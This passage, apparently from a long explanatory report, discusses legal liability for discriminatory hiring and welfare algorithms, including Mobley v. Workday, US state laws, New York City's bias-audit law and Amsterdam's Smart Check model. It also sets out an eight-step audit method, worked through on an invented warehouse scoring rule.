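| Justice Department (recipients of federal money) | Repealed its rules in December 2025 | No, under a 2001 Supreme Court decision |
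| FTC (consumer protection) | Ended enforcement in August 2026 | Not under the FTC Act, which only the agency can enforce |

The retreat matters most in the last two rows, because no private claimant can take the agency's place there. In the other fields private suits are possible, but they are a poor substitute, because an agency can demand a company's records before it brings a case, whereas a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. Burrows, the former chair of the employment commission, describes a 2021 case in which the agency won relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already worked successfully as drivers.

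The statutes themselves may be challenged. The Justice Department's opinion against the employment guidelines relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a recent Supreme Court decision on voting rights. Burrows replies that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race to draw an electoral district, while Title VII's rule on disparate effects protects workers of every race.

### What the states have added

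Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems. Evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim under these regulations. So are how recent and thorough the testing was and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test, though the regulations don't require it. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 on how disparate-impact claims work under state law, including claims about automated tools.

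According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law in effect since 1 October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software.

Colorado went furthest in regulating developers. As passed in 2024, its AI Act required them to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, and to give deployers the information needed for an impact assessment. In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 to allow time for changes. That December, another executive order criticised the Act and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of a possible developer's duty than as a statement of current Colorado law.

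### *Mobley v. Workday*: can the supplier be liable?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

Federal job discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent if Mr Mobley's allegations were true, because employers would then have delegated to its software part of their traditional role, deciding whom to reject and whom to put forward. The use of software instead of a person made no difference to her ruling. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

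On this reasoning, not every software company is liable for what its customers do. The maker of a spreadsheet plays no part in choosing applicants, even if a recruiter uses it to sort them. A supplier whose model recommends or rejects people is much more exposed to liability.

Suing the supplier has practical advantages for claimants. If 100 employers use the same scoring model, an applicant who sues them separately needs 100 sets of records, and each set may be too small to show a disparity. The supplier may hold all the records and can correct the model for everyone. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join an age discrimination claim, because they all challenged the same recommendation system.

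Her ruling of 22 June 2026 widened the case. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she held the law could apply because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. At an earlier hearing, she had called the company's argument "odd". According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, she thought it would perversely subject Workday to the laws of every state and of countries around the world.

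She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. The Americans with Disabilities Act expressly covers selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, so this claim does not depend on the dispute over Title VII. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it.

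Workday says that the allegations are false, that its tools do not make hiring decisions, and that it tests them rigorously. Its further claim that the technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits, does not answer a disparate-impact claim. Workday would have a better defence if test results showed that the software has no significant disparate effect or that its criteria are job-related.

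No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Mills reports that in November 2026 the company asked the judge to split the age claim into individual suits. About 15,000 people have joined that claim, and many of those people may find it too expensive to continue alone if Workday succeeds. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't sue over disparate effects under the federal age discrimination law, so the age claim could fail on appeal for reasons unrelated to AI.

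### Three published proposals

Black, Koepke and colleagues propose a legal duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms. Courts would treat a reasonable search as part of the defendant's justification, so a company that never searched could not claim that its model was necessary. New AI regulations would also require companies to search while building a model and to use the less discriminatory one they find.

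The first part would not need a new statute, but a judge could decide that it shifts the burden of finding an alternative from the claimant, where Title VII places it, to the employer. Defenders of the duty can reply that the employer must already show necessity, which is hard to do without considering alternatives. The second part avoids this dispute but requires legislation.

Canada requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using an automated decision system. A questionnaire assigns the system one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as expert review and human involvement in decisions. Departments must publish the results. In the United States, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act that would require large companies to conduct assessments. The first version was introduced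 in 2019, and none has passed.

**Stronger statutory protection.** Zuiderveen Borgesius would start with better enforcement of discrimination and data protection law, then add rules for particular sectors. For each sector, legislators would ask what purpose the existing rules serve, what risks AI brings and whether the rules still achieve their purpose. The same prediction could be acceptable in insurance, where companies have always treated people differently according to risk, but not in court, where like cases are supposed to be treated alike. But sector-by-sector legislation is slow and leaves gaps, and a hiring model and a lending model may share the same biased target.

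### What a justification could contain

Before release, developers could combine these duties and proposals in one document structured like a proportionality test. No current law requires everything in it. The table separates the duties the AI Act will impose for high-risk systems from further steps that legislators or customers could demand.

| Content | AI Act duty | Further step | Basis for the further step |
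|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | State the intended purpose and what the system optimises for | Describe the aim without mentioning the metric | Inference from the legal test |
| Evidence for the target | State what the data are supposed to measure | Compare the target with a separate measure, group by group | Inference from the health-cost study |
| Groups and circumstances | Examine the data for likely bias | List protected reasons for a low score and situations missing from the test data | Inference from the Deliveroo case |
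| Alternatives | No express duty to compare them | Report every model and target tried, with its disparate effect | Published proposal for models, inference for targets |
| Reasons | Explain key design choices | Explain why the benefit outweighs the remaining harm | Inference from the legal test |
| Withdrawal | Correct or withdraw a system that breaches the Act | Set in advance the results that would end its use | Inference, close to a published proposal |

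Zuiderveen Borgesius's 2018 report for the Council of Europe contains the proposal closest to the last row. The report suggests that public bodies adopt AI systems under a "sunset clause", which would require them to evaluate a system after about three years to see whether it had delivered what they hoped.

For the American health software, for example, the document might give the aim as finding patients who need extra care. As evidence for the target, the developer would have to compare predicted cost with actual illness, and would find that Black patients at the programme's threshold were sicker than white patients there. Under groups and circumstances, the developer would list people who spend little because they have trouble getting to a doctor. Under alternatives, it would list the targets the researchers tried and the results for each. The developer could then easily give reasons for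 choosing a model that predicts illness, but would find it very hard to justify one that predicts cost.

For the last item, the developer might promise to withdraw the model if one group at the threshold was more than 10% sicker than another in two consecutive quarters. The 10% figure is invented, but the gap in the original software was more than twice as large. The manufacturer could have found the problem itself, since it was able to repeat the researchers' analysis once they contacted it. It seems to have had the data but no reason to look.

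### Can anyone justify harm that has not happened?

Before release, a developer can only predict a disparate effect. Suppose a hiring model selects 50% of a large test sample from group A, but the developer has records for only 50 people from group B, of whom the model selects 20, or 40%. The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.8. With so few people, group B's true selection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%, so the ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.07. The developer cannot tell whether the model has a serious disparate effect or none.

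It can still report that range and promise to recalculate the ratio after the model has scored 1,000 people from group B. If the rate is still 40%, the range narrows to between 0.74 and 0.86. Meanwhile, a deployer could use the model only to add people to a shortlist, never to reject them. Some effects, such as Deliveroo's penalty for strikers, are foreseeable without a sample.

European discrimination law already covers rules that "would put" a group at a disadvantage, so a justification based on predictions is compatible with it. Because some predictions will be wrong, a regulator should judge the original justification document by what the developer could reasonably have known at the time, and continued use by the results so far.

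### What if the developer does not know the use?

A company that sells a general-purpose model cannot list every job or loan the model might affect. Even a specialised developer may not know where customers will set the cut-off. The AI Act addresses this by tying the developer's duties to an "intended purpose" stated in its instructions and sales materials. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a developer cannot ignore an obvious use by leaving it out of the instructions.

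The developer and deployer could divide the work of justification in a similar way, according to what each controls. The developer would answer for the target, the alternatives it tried and the known limits of its tests. The deployer would answer for its own need, its applicants, its cut-off and what happens after launch. For example, a developer's evidence that a model predicts sales in shops would not show that the model is job-related when a hospital uses it to choose nurses. The hospital would have to find evidence that it is, or stop using the model.

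Under the AI Act, a customer that changes a general-purpose system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The original developer must then give it technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But a developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If a chatbot company put this in its terms and an employer used the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the employer would have a provider's duties but little of the information it needed to meet them.

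Dividing duties between the employer and the supplier also lets each blame the other. The employer may say that it trusted the supplier's tests, an excuse that *Bridges* blocks for British public authorities. The supplier may say that the employer made the decision, but the agency theory in *Mobley* may block that excuse for American suppliers. A statute could block both excuses by making each company liable for its own part and requiring their contract to specify who holds which records.

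### Would it become paperwork?

A developer that writes its own justification has a strong incentive to make it flattering. Some American lenders already search for less discriminatory alternatives mainly to be seen doing so. A requirement to "consider fairness" would probably lead developers to write a lot about fairness without changing much.

A developer can easily write that a target is appropriate, but a requirement to report how well the target matches a separate measure in each group would force the developer to either run the test or lie. Someone outside the company must also be able to read the document. As amended in 2026, the AI Act lets equality bodies obtain documentation through the national authorities that supervise AI products. The Dutch or French body could use this power in a case like the one against Meta, although for high-risk systems there may be little to request until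 the documentation duties begin.

A documentation requirement also needs legal consequences. In *Bridges* the police lost because they had not made adequate checks, and California's regulations let a court consider the quality of an employer's testing. A legislature could also bar developers from relying in court on a reason they had not recorded before release. This would discourage them from inventing reasons later, but it would be harsh on a small company that had a good reason and failed to record it.

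Cost is a fair objection, and Raposo's criticism of the AI Act suggests that more duties would meet resistance. The Act lets smaller companies use a simplified form for technical documentation. The detail required in a justification could also depend on the stakes, from a page for a model that sorts customer emails to a full comparison of targets for one that decides who gets medical care.

American developers also worry that an honest record could be used against them. If a company writes that model B had a smaller disparate effect but that it chose model A, the record helps a claimant show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. If it writes that it chose B to improve the racial figures, it invites a disparate-treatment claim. Its lawyers may well advise it not to test at all. Colorado's 2024 Act tried to remove this incentive to avoid testing by presuming that developers who met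 its requirements had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. That makes testing safer for the company, but unless someone independent checks the results, it also rewards a developer whose documents are in order even if its model has the wrong target.

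## How would an audit be carried out?

An auditor traces an objective from its wording to its results in use, to find out whom it disadvantages and whether a different objective would serve the same aim with less harm. The eight steps below draw on court decisions, experiments and past audits, and no single source contains all of them. Three of the sources deal directly with documenting or auditing AI systems. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a running record of what a system optimises for. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) studies the bias audits that New York City requires of some employers. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, is a journalistic investigation of a model that the city dropped after a live trial.

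| Step | Question for the auditor | Source of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the objective and its aim | What is the system for, apart from its metric? | Gilbert and colleagues; the European justification test |
| 2. Read the rule for groups it must burden | Who might score badly for a protected reason? | The Bologna court's ruling on Deliveroo |
| 3. Choose the comparison pool | Whom does the rule affect? | The UK Supreme Court's ruling on prison chaplains' pay |
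| 4. Test on held-out data | Is there a gap in records the developer has not used? | Laufer and colleagues' experiment with 100 models |
| 5. Test scenarios the data lack | What happens in circumstances missing from those records? | The Deliveroo ruling; Amsterdam's trial, described by Lighthouse Reports |
| 6. Compare alternatives | Would another objective work as well and do less harm? | The health-cost researchers' test of three targets |
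| 7. Record the justification | Why keep the chosen objective despite its effects? | The European justification test; Gilbert and colleagues |
| 8. Monitor and set triggers for review | What result would reopen the decision? | Gilbert and colleagues; Massachusetts' settlement with the lender Earnest |

### The steps applied to a scoring rule

In the invented example where 480 of 600 men and 240 of 400 women pass a firm's score, suppose the firm runs a warehouse and plans to offer permanent contracts to temporary workers whose output in a calendar quarter reaches a pass mark. It first tests the rule on 1,000 earlier workers. Because it kept all of them on, it knows how well each one later did the job.

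The objective is output per calendar quarter. The aim, stated without the metric, is to keep people who will do the job well. The two differ because quarterly output depends on how many days someone was at work as well as how fast they worked.

The auditor next identifies people who might have low output for a protected reason, most obviously those on sick, maternity or parental leave.

The comparison pool should therefore include everyone the rule will assess, whether or not they took leave. Excluding people who took leave would build the disputed condition into the pool, as excluding the longest-serving chaplains would have in Mr Naeem's case.

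However, the developer's held-out records cover only people who worked the full quarter, because the developer had deleted incomplete quarters as bad data. Among these workers, 480 of 570 men (84.2%) and 240 of 300 women (80%) pass. The selection-rate ratio is 0.95. The *z* statistic is 1.6, so the gap could be due to chance, and a developer who tested only these records would report that the rule was fair.

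The fifth step is to add the missing circumstance. The firm's leave records show that 30 men (5%) and 100 women (25%) were away for some or all of the quarter. If nobody on leave can pass, the auditor can predict the overall pass rates:

men: 95% × 84.2% = 80%

women: 75% × 80% = 60%

The predicted ratio is 0.75. When the firm restores the 130 deleted records, none of those workers passes, and the prediction proves correct.

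One alternative is to score output per day worked. This can't be calculated for someone who was away all quarter, so the new rule uses the most recent quarter in which each person worked. The firm sets the new pass mark so that 720 people still pass.

| | Output per calendar quarter | Output per day worked |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 480 of 600 (80%) | 438 of 600 (73%) |
| Women who pass | 240 of 400 (60%) | 282 of 400 (70.5%) |
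| Selection-rate ratio | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Those chosen who later meet the standard | 612 of 720 (85%) | 619 of 720 (86%) |

The difference of seven good workers could easily be luck, so the firm should not advertise the new rule as more accurate. It only needs to know that the new rule is not noticeably worse. Even if the two rules had chosen no one in common, these results would make it unlikely that the new rule is more than about three percentage points worse. At least 440 people pass under both rules, which reduces the uncertainty further.

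With the number of places fixed, 42 fewer men pass. Before recommending the new rule, the auditor should run the same comparison for workers who take longer on each task because of a disability.

### Can the firm justify the original rule?

The rule's aim is legitimate, since a warehouse needs capable workers. It is less clear whether the rule is suitable, because it identifies fast workers among people who were present but treats a fast worker on leave as a slow one. Sargeant and Magnusson separate true differences between groups from errors in estimating them, and argue that the modeller is legally responsible for the errors. The extra failures among women on leave are such errors, because the women's ability has not changed. A court would also look at what the modeller did to find and reduce these errors, so deleting the incomplete quarters would count against the firm.

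The original rule fails the necessity test because scoring by day worked fills the same number of places about equally well, with a much smaller disparate effect, and the firm already has the records to do this. The original rule therefore has little added benefit to weigh against its harm.

The firm might answer that it needs people who turn up, but a period of leave is weak evidence of poor attendance in later years, and the firm could count unexplained absences separately. If the leave was maternity leave, a European court might treat the penalty as direct discrimination, which the firm could not justify. In the United States, a claimant could propose the new rule as the less discriminatory alternative.

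The firm should record these figures and reasons before it applies either rule to current staff. It should also decide what would trigger another review. Suppose it reviews the new rule whenever the ratio falls below 0.90. If it checks about 100 men and 65 women each month, chance alone would trigger a review roughly one month in four. With 600 men and 400 women, a false alarm would occur in about one check in 20. Some triggers need no statistics, such as a new pass mark, a credible complaint, or a manager's proposal to use the score for redundancies.

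### What the auditor is allowed to see

How many of these steps an outside auditor can carry out depends on access.

| Access | What the auditor could do at the warehouse | What the auditor could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Compare men's and women's pass rates; submit two identical records, one with leave | Find out whether another objective would choose equally good workers |
| Model and data | Find the 130 deleted records; recalculate everyone's score per day worked | Learn why the firm chose calendar quarters |
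| Design records | Read the reasons for the choice and which alternatives the firm rejected | Check those reasons without the data |

An auditor can establish a disparate effect from outputs alone, but usually needs the model and data to judge necessity, and needs the design records to judge the firm's reasons. Design records alone are also weak evidence, because a well-written reason may be false.

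Companies often refuse wider access to protect trade secrets or personal data. Gerchick and colleagues describe a compromise, proposed by other researchers, in which the company lets auditors run any test they like through an interface without showing them the model's internal settings. Auditors could then examine separate parts of a system as well as its final answers.

Amsterdam tried something similar with journalists at Lighthouse Reports. The city handed over code and documents but could not legally share data on individual welfare applicants. Instead, the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports thinks such arrangements could become a model for auditing public-sector algorithms, though this one was slow and required trust, since the city could have sent false figures. The journalists saw no sign that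 it had, but the city could not reproduce how it had split the records into training and test data.

### When nobody has recorded who belongs to which group

The warehouse knows its workers' sex. Many organisations have no such information about some of the people they assess, because applicants decline to answer or nobody asked. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far the missing answers could change a result. If *s* of the *n* people known to belong to a group pass, and *x* people's group is unknown, then

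*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the warehouse had also scored 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women, the women's pass rate would be 240 ÷ 450, or 53%, if they all failed and 290 ÷ 450, or 64%, if they all passed. With men at 80%, the ratio could be from 0.67 to 0.81. If the firm reports that 30 of the 50 passed, the lower end rises to 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues therefore want audits to include results for people who did not disclose their group, which New York's law does not require.

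An auditor can also estimate the missing characteristic, as researchers did from names and addresses in a study of US tax audits. Errors in these estimates tend to make a gap look smaller if they are unrelated to who passes. For example, suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another pass, a ratio of 0.75, and the estimates place 90% of each group's members correctly. If the groups are the same size, the auditor will measure pass rates of 78% and 62%, a ratio of 0.79.

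The problem is much worse for small minorities. If the second group has only 50 members among 1,000 people, the estimate correctly assigns 45 of them to the group but also assigns 95 members of the majority to it. Two thirds of the people counted as the minority then belong to the majority, and the measured ratio is 0.92. If the mistakes are related to who passes, they can exaggerate a gap instead of shrinking it. This is why the tax researchers estimated the gap in two ways.

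European data protection law adds a legal obstacle. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations to use data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, even to check an AI system for discrimination. Estimating someone's ethnicity from other personal data falls under the same ban. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the exceptions, such as explicit consent and substantial public interest, seldom cover bias testing, but some discrimination lawyers disagree. The ban is itself partly meant to prevent discrimination, since an employer that does not know an applicant's religion cannot easily act on it.

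Sex and age are not on the GDPR's restricted list, so a European warehouse could compare men and women under the ordinary data protection rules. To compare ethnic groups, it would probably have to rely on the AI Act's permission to use such data when strictly necessary to detect bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the organisation must first rule out synthetic and anonymised data, and must limit re-use of the real data and apply state-of-the-art security. "Strictly necessary" may also rule out collecting ethnicity when a paired test would answer the question, since changing the name on a CV requires no information about any real applicant. But the auditor may still need the data to compare the actual groups.

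### New York City's compulsory audits

Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Covered employers must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such software. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

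The median is a strange choice, because employers set their own pass marks. At the warehouse, 72% of workers pass, so an audit at the median would test a cut-off the firm doesn't use. The law also doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began and found 18 reports and 13 notices. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because it applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one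 would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they have a financial reason to decide that it doesn't. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a published disparity could lead to a more expensive discrimination lawsuit.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for the audits published up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. An earlier count seemed more reassuring because 96% of its 386 ratios were above 0.8. But those ratios came from only 13 reports, about 30 each, so even if only 4% are low, there is on average at least one low ratio per report.

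Even these figures may be too favourable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Where audits disclosed how many, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. If those applicants resembled the ones with known data, the figure would be 28%.

Some audits had little to do with the software's real effects. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few records, and some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

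The city did little to catch such problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, which called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

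Enforcement may now become stricter. According to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division that can handle investigations involving large amounts of data. The firm advises companies to list the automated tools they use in hiring. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still cover only part of the eight-step sequence. An employer can comply fully without saying what its software is for, trying another objective, or justifying a gap between groups.

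Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to register an audit before using a tool, and that regulators keep every audit in one public place. During the research, several employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which made it hard to see whether a tool had improved. They also recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores, giving auditors more access, and naming the people who decide what to do about the results.

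### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam did much more than New York requires and still failed. The city wanted software to decide which welfare applications to investigate, as caseworkers had done until then. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real problems among them, and avoid bias. Its "Smart Check" model used 15 inputs, none of which explicitly referred to sex, ethnicity or nationality. The target was whether caseworkers had considered similar past applications worth investigating, and the city admitted that these labels were partly subjective.

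A wrong flag could have serious consequences, because investigators may demand bank statements or visit people's homes. The city tested the first model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without affecting the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published that model's results by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
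| Share wrongly flagged, of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse in the first three rows and Dutch applicants do worse in the last. The rows conflict because caseworkers labelled the two groups at different rates. The figures imply that they considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, against 47% of the Dutch ones. When these rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't equalise every measure at once. If the caseworkers were harsher on non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference is bias, and none of the four measures would reveal it.

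The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then changed the weights of the training records, and the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. But the change widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants on the third measure.

In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Investigations increased, and the share that found a problem barely changed. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

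The model failed partly because over half of its training records were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. As a result, it greatly overestimated how many recipients warranted investigation. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias.

Amsterdam's experience is strong evidence for testing a system under real conditions, but a trial can harm the people in it. The city could have run the corrected model on current applications without using its results, while caseworkers continued to decide. This would have protected applicants and let the city compare the model with the caseworkers, which it could not do once the model replaced them. Still, the city was right to stop the trial after seeing the results, and many organisations never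 check for discriminatory effects. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

People close to Smart Check still disagree about whether better testing could have saved the project. In an article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, de Koning, an official, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while de Zwart, a critic, thought no technical change could remove the risk to applicants' rights. The trial cannot settle this disagreement, because de Zwart's objection would apply even to an accurate model.

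### Reward Reports as a record of design choices

The Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness* and last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. But it still includes Amsterdam's pre-trial claims that the model chose applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city had also completed data protection and human rights assessments. Such documents are of limited use if nobody revises them when the evidence changes.

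Reward Reports are meant to solve this problem. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents them as a third kind of document, alongside "datasheets", which describe training data, and "model cards", which describe a finished model. A Reward Report describes what the system optimises for. To show why this needs its own record, Gilbert and colleagues give the example of two navigation systems that share a traffic model but will suggest different routes if one minimises travel time and the other minimises fuel.

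In a Reward Report, designers record the objective, the feasible alternatives they considered, their assumptions, and the evidence that would prove those assumptions wrong. They update the report whenever they change the system or learn something from its use. Despite the name, the method also suits systems that don't use reinforcement learning. The warehouse's report might begin like this.

| Entry | First version | After the audit |
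|---|---|---|
| Objective | Output per calendar quarter | Output per day worked, in the last quarter worked |
| Main assumption | Everyone works the whole quarter | People work at their earlier pace when they return from leave |
| Alternatives considered | None | Output per calendar quarter, with the results of both rules |
| Evidence against the assumption | People who took leave fail far more often | People who took leave meet the standard less often than others with the same score |

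An auditor who had the first version would have known to ask about leave even before seeing any pass rates. The last row also gives the firm something specific to monitor.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. The samples show that the format can describe very different systems, but they don't show that it changes what developers do. A Reward Report also depends on its authors' honesty and imagination. If the warehouse's designers had never thought about leave, they might have written only that the score measures productivity, so someone else still has to read the rule and test it.
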